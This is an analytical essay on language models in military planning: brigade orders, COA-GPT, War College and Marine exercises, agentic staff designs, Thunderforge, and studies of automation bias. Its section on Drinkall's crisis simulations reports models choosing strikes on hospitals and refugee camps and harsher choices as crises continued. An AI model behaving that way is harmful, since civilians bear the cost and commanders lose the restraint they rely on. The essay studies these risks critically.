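The commander, the operations officer and the plans officer built the courses of action by hand at the map. The staff also did not use AI to set the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, accept risk, authorise fires or sign orders. The officers argue that an officer's commission exists for these acts because someone has to answer for them. They do not base this division of work on any regulation.

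Bell gave a technical reason for excluding AI from courses of action, saying that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". Neither he nor his officers describe a trial in which a model proposed plans and the staff rejected them, so his claim is better evidence of what an experienced commander believes than of what the models could do. The headline of Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) makes it sound like a test result. People misread terrain too. Pitts recalls an operations officer who assigned his tanks a firing position with a large hill between it and the objective.

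Bell also limited where soldiers used the tools. According to DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026), he put AI on the staff "where we could control it" and wanted soldiers to be able to fight without it.

### The errors, and how to catch the next ones

The section chiefs found wrong unit names in the AI output, along with inverted phase lines, the map lines that commanders use to coordinate an advance. They also found control measures (named features such as routes and boundaries) that sounded right but didn't exist in the original order. Some travel times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The officers warn that any of these errors could have led soldiers to fire on their own side or miss a rendezvous with another unit.

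A program could compare every unit name and control measure with the lists in the division's order, which would catch most of the invented ones. Inverted phase lines are harder to spot in the text because both names are real, so someone has to follow the plan on the map. An officer needs to calculate travel times separately. A reviewer who only reads the draft for sense could miss all four errors, since the writing was fluent and in the correct format.

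To catch such errors, the officers recommend a single authoritative copy of the plan, version control, and a named validator for each type of product. They don't describe a formal system of this kind at Fort Polk, but one could work as follows. Suppose the engineer officer validates the obstacle plan. The engineer checks version 4 against the map, corrects it and approves it by name. If another officer then moves a phase line in the authoritative copy, the plan becomes version 5, and the software marks the engineer's approval as out of date for every obstacle the change affects. A battalion can tell from the version number whether its copy is current. The commander still signs the order and knows who checked each part.

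Each validator needs a deputy, or the system will stall while the validator sleeps. Validators also need time set aside for checking, but the officers don't say how long their section chiefs spent on it. They say that a brigade that adopts AI without these arrangements is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it. That seems too strong for a tool that only generates questions, but it is a reasonable warning about one that drafts orders.

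### How much the rotation shows

The officers who ran the experiment also wrote this report on it, and no similar staff planned the same operation without AI. They say they worked much faster than most brigades but don't give the other brigades' times. They also don't say how many errors they caught, and their account doesn't show how many they missed.

The brigade had spent a year bringing AI into its planning. In *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023), an analyst at the Army's lessons-learned centre writes that staffs consistently do better in exercises when they have practised the process beforehand. Practice and good templates may therefore explain part of the brigade's speed.

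Bell credits the early orders with helping his defence hold. He says brigades at Fort Polk usually publish their defensive order about when Geronimo's scouts set out, while his was ready 72 hours ahead. The battalions could then build every planned obstacle and add more. This is plausible, but the brigade also brought over 500 drones and new electronic warfare equipment, so the result doesn't show how much AI helped.

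Extra time doesn't guarantee a better plan either. Pitts watched a battalion attack an airfield with a plan it had written weeks earlier, little more than a parachute drop and a route to a circle on the map. Afterwards he gave the staff time to try again, and in 15 minutes they produced something much better. Bell's staff at least spent their time usefully, averaging a little over four hours of wargaming.

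The conditions also favored the software. The officers describe their tools' environment as benign, connected and unclassified. Geronimo attacked the brigade's communications, but according to Bell the main planning post stayed at an airfield for the first four days. In a war, the division's order would usually be classified, so a staff couldn't give it to a commercial model on the open internet.

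### COA-GPT

In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich, two scientists at the Army Research Laboratory, used OpenAI's GPT-4 models, without retraining them, to automate the step that Bell's staff did by hand. Their prompt contained instructions, a few sentences of doctrine on types of attack and defence, the mission, a description of the terrain, and the type and position of every friendly and enemy unit. Some versions of the system also received an image of the map.

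Within seconds, the model returned a plan with a name, a short explanation and one command for each friendly unit. Each command was either to move to a point, fighting anything the unit met, or to attack a particular enemy unit. A person could ask for changes in ordinary language, and a simulator then played out the result.

The researchers tested it in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by bridge, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The enemy followed a script, defending fixed positions while its aircraft flew a set patrol. A plan gained ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each friendly unit that was destroyed or retreated across a bridge.

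Even without human feedback, the text-only version beat the earlier AI programs on average. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert, whose results varied more. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because its units kept the same command throughout, while the expert steered units with a mouse and keyboard.

The score is more impressive given that handicap, but less so given the human feedback. COA-GPT did best after people had told it to send both aircraft against the enemy's aircraft, guard one bridge with only the scout, and split most of the remaining force into two groups to attack the artillery. Those instructions contain much of the plan. Each version's 50 simulations tested only five plans, each run ten times in a game with little randomness. The terrain description listed a river and four bridges by two-dimensional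 coordinates, so the test can't settle Bell's doubt about three-dimensional space. Models have also improved greatly since GPT-4.

### Gallitelli's objections

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, thinks such tools can help a staff by producing dozens of options where people have time for two or three. His main complaint is about the score, which he compares to the American body counts in Vietnam. Those counts encouraged units to exaggerate enemy deaths and were a poor measure of who was winning. Similarly, a plan that destroys the most enemy units may score higher than one that goes round them and achieves the mission with less fighting.

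The scoring details support him. As Goecks and Waytowich describe it, a plan gets no points for seizing the objective, even though that was the purpose of the mission. A unit that crosses a bridge and is then destroyed scores zero, the same as one that stays safely behind.

He also objects that the simulation leaves out what Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, called friction and uncertainty. The simulation gave COA-GPT the position of every enemy unit, and COA-GPT's own units never got lost or misunderstood an order. This omission may be the most serious problem, because finding the enemy is often the hardest part of planning. Gallitelli proposes a successor to COA-GPT that would estimate its own uncertainty and revise its orders as a battle develops.

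His warning about overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and fails on new ones, is less convincing if taken strictly. Nobody trained COA-GPT on this battle, whereas one of the programs it beat was trained on 112,000 simulated battles. He is right, though, that success in one game doesn't show that the plans would work elsewhere. He also objects that users can't see a model's reasoning, but an officer can at least read a 16-command plan and judge it without knowing how the model arrived at it.

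Field evidence is still limited. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a South Korean design that would automate planning from mission analysis to the choice of a plan, but they don't test it with a staff. They note that few public evaluations of complete systems exist.

### When the draft has already described the problem

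The brigade's officers distinguish clerical work, which AI may do, from conceptual work, which people must do. Turning speech into an order fits the clerical category fairly well because the staff has already made the plan, and anyone can compare the draft with the transcript. But wording can change a plan. Pitts contrasts an order to establish a firing position with an order to stop enemy forces from reinforcing an objective. A company that can't reach the position may not know what to do under the first order, but still knows under the second.

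The boundary is much weaker in mission analysis. Listing implied tasks takes judgement, because the tool has to infer what the division wants but didn't write down. Pitts says an inexperienced staff copies "conduct river crossing" onto its list and moves on, while a better one asks where the banks are firm enough for a bridge. If a machine produces a neat list, copied tasks could easily be mistaken for analysis.

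The description of the problem also shapes the plans that follow. In another of Pitts's examples, a unit with an attached engineer company sees enemy anti-tank weapons as its main difficulty and plans to suppress them so that the engineers can clear a path through the obstacles. Without engineers, the obstacles become the main difficulty, and the commander might ask for help or look for a way around them. If a draft overlooks the loss of the engineers, officers can write every course of action themselves and still produce an excellent plan for the wrong problem.

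The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that early mistakes cause more trouble as planning continues. Anchoring, which researchers have also seen in wargames, makes these mistakes harder to notice. The brigade's officers say approvingly that a staff with a structured draft behaves very differently from one facing empty paragraphs, but that difference is also a reason for caution.

A staff could keep most of the speed if the commander and operations officer read the division's order and wrote down the main problem before opening the AI's analysis. This might take half an hour of the 23 hours. They could then investigate any differences between the two versions. Someone should also read the whole order for tasks the AI missed, because checking only the tasks it listed can't reveal those it left out.

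## Theatre and crisis planning with language models

The brigade at Fort Polk planned a single defence in about a day, but a combatant command plans for a theatre, the whole region in its charge, and some of its plans take months to write. A campaign plan sets out how the command will use exercises, patrols, bases and help to allies over several years. A contingency plan prepares for an event that may never happen, such as an attack on an ally. When a crisis breaks out, planners have days or weeks to adapt the most relevant contingency plan or write a new one, and to give political leaders a choice of responses.

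Much of theatre and crisis planning consists of reading and writing long documents, which suits language models. Dozens of people may read a plan before anyone acts on it, but this is less of a safeguard than it seems, because readers can catch a wrong fact much more easily than a wrong description of the problem.

### Why a wrong frame is hard to see

Staff can check every line of a draft plan and still miss that it pursues the wrong objective. If the draft assumes that a port can unload ten ships a day when it can unload four, anyone who telephones the port will find the mistake. But suppose political leaders want merchant ships to get through a blockade without a battle, and the draft sets out to sink the blockading fleet. Checking it line by line won't reveal the problem, because its figures for missiles, fuel and sailing times may all be right.

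As in a brigade's mission analysis, every later step builds on an error like this. In a theatre headquarters those steps can take 40 people six weeks, and an officer who doubts the original question is asking them to start again. Events may not expose the mistake either, because most contingency plans are replaced without being used.

### Two exercises at the Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game about the Pacific played on 18 July 2025 by officers taking a course for theatre army staffs at the US Army War College. One team planned with Donovan, a Scale AI tool running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of earlier experiments, the team had been discouraged from using it at the very start. The players asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed, in an early phase of the game.

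Donovan's plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The team adopted it, and 30 minutes into the game the players realised it couldn't work. Even then, one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the episode delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

The half-hour spent on a bad plan looks like anchoring. The player's reply is a clear case of automation bias, because the team had already found the evidence against the plan. The game also helped the team by exposing the shortage of resources as soon as players tried to carry out the plan, whereas a real command could discover it months later. A logistics officer with an independent list of ships and ammunition could have caught the shortage at the outset.

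In the other exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists on their basic course had to propose an American policy response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. But neither the students nor Donovan's output had mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator noticed that the students had left it out, and said that students had been doing so ever since it stopped being a popular subject in the news.

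Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason abductively, by which they mean drawing inferences about a situation without precedent, and that no amount of prompting would overcome this. The exercise is weak evidence for such a general claim. The students missed Taiwan too, and the large amounts of public text used to train such a model must include many articles about China that mention it. A simpler explanation for the tool's omission is that neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, so the tool worked within the problem as given. The article doesn't report whether anyone asked Donovan what the proposal had left out.

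Even the simpler explanation is worrying for a planning staff. Officers may hope that a model will supply considerations they have forgotten, but if its answer follows their own description of the problem, even a well-written answer can repeat their omission. The person who noticed the omission in this case had seen many groups do the exercise and could compare them.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and the War College is expanding its experiments. They don't report how a team without the Donovan tool handled the same resource limits, so the July game can't show that Donovan made the players worse at handling them.

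### Where Marine students used the tool

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College observed its students throughout the 2024–2025 academic year. It ran five planning exercises and gave a small number of students a language-model tool in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), by a faculty member and a graduate of the college, draws on surveys of the students and the vendor's records of how often they used the tool.

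Students used the tool most early in planning, especially in mission analysis, when a team is still collecting ideas about the problem. Use fell in the later steps, although those who kept using it reported better answers. Chapa and Cantu suspect that these were simply the keener students, who had learned to use the tool well.

Students also used the tool more when they worked outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer said he was much more eager to use it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. He expected it to be better on the basics of an unfamiliar field than on the finer points of his own. In the last and largest exercise, many students had jobs that matched their training, and they often found nothing new in the tool's answers. That exercise also came at the end of the year, so use may have dropped partly because the novelty had faded.

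The artillery officer's reasoning is sensible, but relying on the model for unfamiliar work makes its mistakes harder to catch. An artillery officer who would notice an impossible rate of fire in a draft may not notice an impossible rate of unloading when filling in as a supply planner. The students also used the model heavily in mission analysis, so they relied on it most for defining the problem and for the subjects they knew least about, where they had the least chance of seeing its mistakes.

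Working in groups gave students some protection, because they often settled questions by asking one another instead of using the tool. Chapa and Cantu treat this mainly as an obstacle to adoption. They want planning teams to have prompt templates, trained coaches, and set checkpoints at which everyone must bring in the AI's output, including during mission analysis and risk assessment. But teams should be careful about replacing conversations between colleagues, because a supply planner can explain where a figure came from and can be embarrassed by a wrong one.

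Wilcox and Metcalf give nearly the opposite advice. They recommend thinking about the problem before consulting the model. The two recommendations are compatible if officers write their own analysis first, because Chapa and Cantu want them to compare it with the machine's.

### The case for replacing the Napoleonic staff

Some researchers think that fitting AI into existing staffs is the wrong aim. A study published in July 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues for replacing the numbered sections, a form of organisation about 200 years old. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, say that these staffs are too slow and too easy to find. Chinese doctrine aims to paralyse American command networks with cyber-attacks, jamming and long-range strikes, and a large headquarters in one place might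 not survive the opening hours. A small, dispersed staff with AI agents could. (An agent is software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal without waiting for instructions at each one.)

They also expect agents to cut planning from days to minutes, so that an outnumbered force can act before its enemy adjusts. In Defense One (2025), Jensen describes the alternative as a trap in which armed forces keep adding people to deal with increasingly complex problems. *Beyond Linear Planning*, an article published by Marine Corps University, makes a related case for agents in campaign planning, noting that human planners are biased, overloaded and working from incomplete information. This is a fair reply to the War College stories, since planners often framed problems badly before they had Donovan.

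Jensen and Strohmeyer describe three possible staffs:

| Design | What the agents do | What people do | Weakness the study admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | Each section has its own agent, and the agents pass results to one another | Small expert sections review the output before it reaches the commander | Sections may pull in different directions, and an enemy can attack the links |
| Relational | Rival groups of agents each run a complete planning cycle | A "switcher", probably the commander, compares the rival plans | A switcher without enough experience will ask the wrong questions |
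| Adaptive | Planning agents draft, and operations agents adjust the drafts as supplies and threats change | A small staff steers the planning agents | Constant changes can overload people and hide the reasons for a recommendation |

With the Relational Staff, a commander could tell one group of agents to plan a defence that wears the enemy down and another to plan an early attack, then compare the plans. This is attractive for human oversight because two serious alternatives should make the commander less likely to settle on a first draft. But rival groups that run on the same model and read the same briefing could make the same omission, such as leaving Taiwan out of both plans.

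To compare the designs, the researchers held three workshops with experienced officers and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to assess each staff against a Chinese blockade, a campaign of strikes and a landing. The models scored every design repeatedly, apparently on a five-point scale, which gave 90 scores for each:

| Design | Blockade | Strikes | Landing | Reported overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
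| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend starting experiments with the Adaptive Staff. They write in their summary that it came first in every scenario, but the Relational Staff clearly won the landing scenario. The Adaptive Staff's overall average also appears to be wrong. If each scenario counted equally, it would be 4.23 instead of the reported 4.39, while the other two averages would match the reported figures. The Adaptive Staff would still come first overall.

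A bigger problem is that the scores measure language models' opinions of written descriptions. No one staffed these headquarters or gave them a plan to write, and the researchers acknowledge that the models' answers often assumed the agents and networks would work. The statistically significant differences show that the models rated one description higher fairly consistently, but not that the staff it describes would plan better. The published scores also don't include the existing staff, which the researchers want to replace.

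The Pentagon's digital and AI office funded the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells planning software, but neither fact refutes the argument. The study recommends several years of wargames with competing designs, outside evaluation and reports to Congress. That would be a much better test of the argument than the one in the study.

Wilcox and Metcalf reply that current language models are a poor foundation for such staffs. In earlier War College experiments, the models couldn't calculate reliably, reason properly about geography, or remember material beyond the amount of text they can process at once. An agent that carries out many tasks in sequence would depend on these abilities without a person checking between steps. This objection applies to particular models, and Wilcox and Metcalf accept that the technology is improving. Their more lasting objection is that a commander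 can't take responsibility for a process too fast to understand.

The two sides disagree less here than they seem to. Jensen and Strohmeyer concede that early in a blockade, when the rules are unclear and the political stakes are high, human discretion may prevent a wider war. They cite the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders during the Cuban Missile Crisis. They still prefer the Adaptive Staff because they expect its speed to matter more once the situation becomes clear. Someone must still decide when that has happened, and a wrong frame can make a situation look clearer than it is.

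### Thunderforge

The Pentagon had ordered a system with some of these features before the study appeared. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, chose Scale AI to lead a prototype called Thunderforge. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that Thunderforge combines Scale AI's agents with software from Anduril and language models from Microsoft. *AI for war plans* says the prototype is meant to speed up large-scale planning by helping staffs manage masses of operational data.

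Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to receive Thunderforge first, for campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment, according to Defense One (2025). The announcement didn't give the contract's value. In October 2025, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, still listed Thunderforge as a pilot at those two commands, with a plan to extend it to the others. It was therefore still a prototype on trial in late 2025, which isn't evidence that either command has based a real plan on its output.

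Drinkall adds that the system should draft plans and orders and automatically wargame courses of action. Combining these tasks in one system saves time but weakens the wargame as a check. If the software uses the assumption that an ally will open its airfields in both the draft plan and the wargame, the plan can win a thousand simulated battles without anyone learning what happens if the ally refuses. The staff would need to list the assumptions separately and deliberately change some of them.

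CSIS's *Lost in Definition* recommends charts that show commanders which tasks an agent may do alone and who is responsible for its mistakes. For a system like Thunderforge, the chart should also name the person who may change the wargame's assumptions. Otherwise, a planner could improve a weak plan's results by making the simulated enemy easier to defeat.

### Language models in simulated crises

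Drinkall's own experiment tested what models do when they make the decisions themselves. He adapted a method that Rivera and colleagues used in 2024 to measure how readily models escalate a crisis. Six invented countries faced an aerial conflict over 14 turns, with one language model controlling all six. Each country could take three actions a turn from a menu of 30, which ranged from messages and peace moves to air strikes. Another prompt summarised the results and started the next turn.

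He ran the simulation 30 times each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Each model had ten runs set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. The menu included five strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and the military.

| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
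|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

All three models therefore chose some strikes that appear to break the legal duty to distinguish civilian from military targets. The difference between Gemini and Llama is statistically significant on both measures of civilian strikes. GPT-4o had clearly fewer runs with a civilian strike than Llama, but the data don't show a clear difference between GPT-4o and Gemini. The region made little difference to civilian strikes.

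With six countries each taking three actions per turn, a 14-turn run allows 252 actions. Choosing them at random from the menu would produce about 42 civilian strikes per run, so even Llama avoided such strikes most of the time. However, the strikes were concentrated in certain runs, and every model averaged around five per run where any occurred. This is possibly because the countries, all played by the same model, were retaliating against each other.

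Because of this bunching, a short test can miss civilian strikes. If one run in six contains them, an evaluator who runs the model five times has a 40% chance of seeing none. A staff could approve a model after such a test and only later get a run that contains civilian strikes.

The expected harm also grew as the crisis continued. Drinkall gave each strike on a civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure based on past attacks, from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test based on a single answer would miss this rise. Drinkall cites such tests, including a set of 400 diplomatic problems written by experts and a study that counted how often models refused openly unlawful orders. A model could refuse a plainly illegal order and still make increasingly harsh choices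 over two weeks of planning.

Drinkall cautions that half the actions on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. The simulation also left out random events and uncertain information, and its casualty figures are useful only for comparing models. Newer models have since replaced the public ones he tested. No people played the same scenario, so the results can't show whether the models were more or less restrained than officers would have been.

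These studies also can't show what a staff would do with a model's advice, because the models acted for whole countries, with no lawyer or commander to stop them. In a headquarters, a steady preference for force would be harder to notice than a proposal to bomb a hospital, because each proposal might be defensible on its own. The War College exercise gives a small hint of such a preference, since Donovan's first recommendation was much more aggressive than the students' final one. An evaluator could look for it by having officers and models respond to the same crisis separately, then comparing how often each chose force.

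### Does more time produce better checking?

More time helps when the staff use it to collect information that the draft lacked. A theatre staff can ask an embassy whether an ally will open its airfields, send a team to measure a pier, or have another headquarters count the available tankers. An air-defence crew doesn't have time to do any of this. A command with weeks to plan has little excuse for a plan that ignores resources, as Donovan's did.

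Extra reviewers help less if they all start from the same draft. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing that a plan answers the wrong question. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 83%. If they all read the same polished summary and each assumes that the planning team settled the question weeks ago, the chance may stay close to 30%. The old record behind the Minab strike, for example, had potential readers for about ten years.

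The time may also disappear if, as with targeting, a commander uses faster software to ask for more, such as six plans instead of one. An Adaptive Staff would make review harder because its plans never become final. Reviewers would need a frozen version, as with the draft ammunition orders.

Theatre planners would also benefit from writing down the main problem before they open the tool, as a brigade could. Their page should also cover what political leaders want to avoid and which countries the plan affects. A second group, preferably including a diplomat or a regional specialist, could write its own page without seeing the first. If only one page mentions Taiwan, the planners have found the gap early, when fixing it takes only an afternoon.

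Wilcox and Metcalf suggest that, in the weeks that follow, officers who find they no longer understand the plan well enough to explain it should stop and work without the tool until they do. A staff planning over several months has time for that pause. A commander can test whether officers still understand the plan by asking the briefing officer to defend it with the screen switched off.

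## How officers respond to machine advice in experiments

The Patriot crews and the War College team both trusted a machine too much, but such episodes can't show how common the error is, because nobody records the times an officer rejects bad advice. In experiments, researchers can count how often people follow bad advice and how often they reject it. They give people a task with a known answer, offer advice that is sometimes wrong, and record who follows it.

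Experiments can also measure the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Making officers more suspicious of machines to prevent overreliance could therefore lead to other deadly errors.

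### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets, 45% of the 529 taking a compulsory international relations course, volunteered in return for a tiny bonus in their marks. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, taken from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries.

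Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using a guide to the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

After giving a first answer, people usually received advice and could then keep or change their answer. Some rounds had no advice. The researchers randomly varied three things about the advice: whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described this adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

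The researchers measured automation bias by counting the times someone switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. They used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could check the answer against the guide.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
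| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the rounds where it was wrong (adjusted for age, sex, practice score and views of AI) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9% and 8.3% figures count the same errors, the first as a share of all rounds and the second as a share of the rounds in which the AI was wrong, which were about half the total. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The difference is statistically significant, although the cadets made only 20 such errors.

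Cadets and members of the public both responded to the AI much as they did to the human analyst. Cadets changed 6.5% of their answers after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, while the public changed 12.1% and 11.1%. (Another table in the paper gives overall rates about twice as high, with no explanation.) Some apparent automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice, whether from a person or a machine.

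The cadets may have done better for reasons other than their military education. They were better at the task than the public from the start, more of them were men, and more had studied science or engineering. They also took the survey three years later, when AI tools had become much more familiar. The researchers say they can't prove that training made the difference.

The cadets in the West Point experiment weren't experienced staff officers, and the survey took them a median of 12 minutes. An officer who has used a tool for six months may trust it much more or much less than on the first day. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. The West Point experiment also couldn't measure how often people miss a problem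 because the machine raises no alarm, as reportedly happened before the Minab strike.

### What the aversion figure counts

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and the public were about equally averse to the algorithm. However, their figures appear to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it when the algorithm agreed with them.

The AI gave correct advice in about 258 of the cadets' 516 easier rounds, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. If they identified aircraft as well as they had during practice, about 199 of the 258 first answers already matched the advice. The AI therefore offered a useful correction in about 59 rounds, and the cadets rejected it in about 30, or roughly half. The same calculation for the public gives about 304 rejections in 382 rounds, or roughly four-fifths.

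This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and showed the aircraft clearly. But it suggests that cadets may have been better than the public at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice, which is more encouraging than the published result.

### What experience with AI does

The aircraft task comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from quiz questions, programming experience, use of AI products and general familiarity with AI. The chance that a person changed their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the lowest scores, 25% for those with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest.

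Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their account, a beginner distrusts AI, someone who has used it a few times trusts it too much, and an expert knows when to check. The explanation is plausible, but the 20%, 25% and 16% figures include all changes of answer, even those from wrong to right, so a person who changes more answers may be making better use of good advice.

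The 2026 results only partly support the theory. Cadets scored higher on AI background than the public (0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1) and made fewer errors, as the theory predicts. But Kahn and colleagues found that in the rounds with wrong advice, belonging to the West Point group predicted whether a person followed it, while AI background did not. Something else about the cadets, perhaps their motivation or their habit of following a checklist, may matter more than knowing about AI.

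The cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting. Yet more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while among the public clearly more people agreed than disagreed. This suggests that people can be enthusiastic about a tool and still doubt its accuracy.

### When people can't check the answer

People follow wrong advice much more often when they have nothing to check it against. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people a series of images, each displayed for about two-thirds of a second and marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember which mark it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant chose again before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

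When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72% of all rounds, but only 54% of their final answers were right after the robot disagreed. The researchers designed the task to make people feel the seriousness of the decision, and they don't claim it resembles real drone operations. The West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas these participants had only an uncertain memory. An officer looking at a blurred image with no second source is probably closer to the participants in the robot experiment.

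A good record can also make a tool more persuasive when it is wrong. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

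### Time pressure

In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds with AI advice. Those rounds both gave people less time and hid a feature, so the result doesn't show how much of the increase came from the shorter time and how much from the missing information.

A medical experiment separates them better. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They worked alone first, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

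The countdown didn't make automation bias more frequent. With or without it, wrong AI advice turned a right judgement into a wrong one in 19 of 280 cases, about 7%. But the errors in those cases were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points from the true value, compared with 19 without it. Participants also moved further towards the AI's estimate under time pressure. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means copying it, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

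Under the countdown, the AI still reduced the average error overall, from 15.3 points to 12.2. Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier studies found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less. In their own field, as in a targeting cell, the pressure usually comes from a long queue of cases, which a countdown may not reproduce.

### How many errors get past a reviewer

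A simple calculation shows what a catch rate means for a staff:

**errors that get through = outputs × share that are wrong × share of errors the reviewer misses**

Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time and a reviewer catches 30% of its errors. These figures are invented. Of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong, and the reviewer catches 15 of them and misses 35. If time pressure halves the catch rate to 15%, the reviewer catches seven or eight.

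| Invented case, per 1,000 outputs | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 50 |
| One reviewer who catches 30% | 15 | 35 |
| One hurried reviewer who catches 15% | 7.5 | 42.5 |
| Two independent reviewers who each catch 30% | 25.5 | 24.5 |
| Two hurried, independent reviewers who each catch 15% | 13.9 | 36.1 |

Halving the catch rate lets through only 7.5 more errors per 1,000 outputs, because this reviewer was already missing most errors. But time pressure often comes from having more outputs to review. If the staff handles 2,000 outputs in the time it used to spend on 1,000, and the catch rate halves as a result, 85 errors get through instead of 35.

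A second reviewer helps if both reviewers have enough time and work separately. In this example, two hurried reviewers let slightly more errors through than one unhurried reviewer, so a commander who adds a second check by halving the time for the first may gain nothing. A second reviewer who relies on the first also adds little, as with the readers of a theatre plan.

The reviewer may also reject outputs that are right. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of the 950 right outputs, the staff loses 19 good ones in order to stop 15 bad ones. That is worthwhile when each output proposes an attack on a building, but not when each warns troops to take cover.

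### Judging before seeing the advice

Hiding the machine's advice until the officer has written down an answer should reduce anchoring. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes a general experiment, without AI advice, in which a misleading number pulled people's estimates towards it more strongly if they saw it before the background information than if they saw it after. The effect was medium-sized, about half a standard deviation.

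It is less clear whether the delay protects people once the advice appears. Participants in the robot experiment judged first and still reversed most of the answers the robot disputed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), another general study, had 552 American adults check health claims, with some seeing the AI's answer first and others the evidence first. Those who saw the evidence first did no better on a later test, and if anything slightly worse. But the AI's answers were always right, and the groups differed in more than the order, so the study can't show whether judging first helps people reject wrong advice.

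Showing the advice only after the officer has answered still has a practical advantage, because it leaves a record of the unaided answer. A staff could later count how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. Most planners have time to answer first, but a Patriot crew doesn't.

### Training, labels and seeded errors

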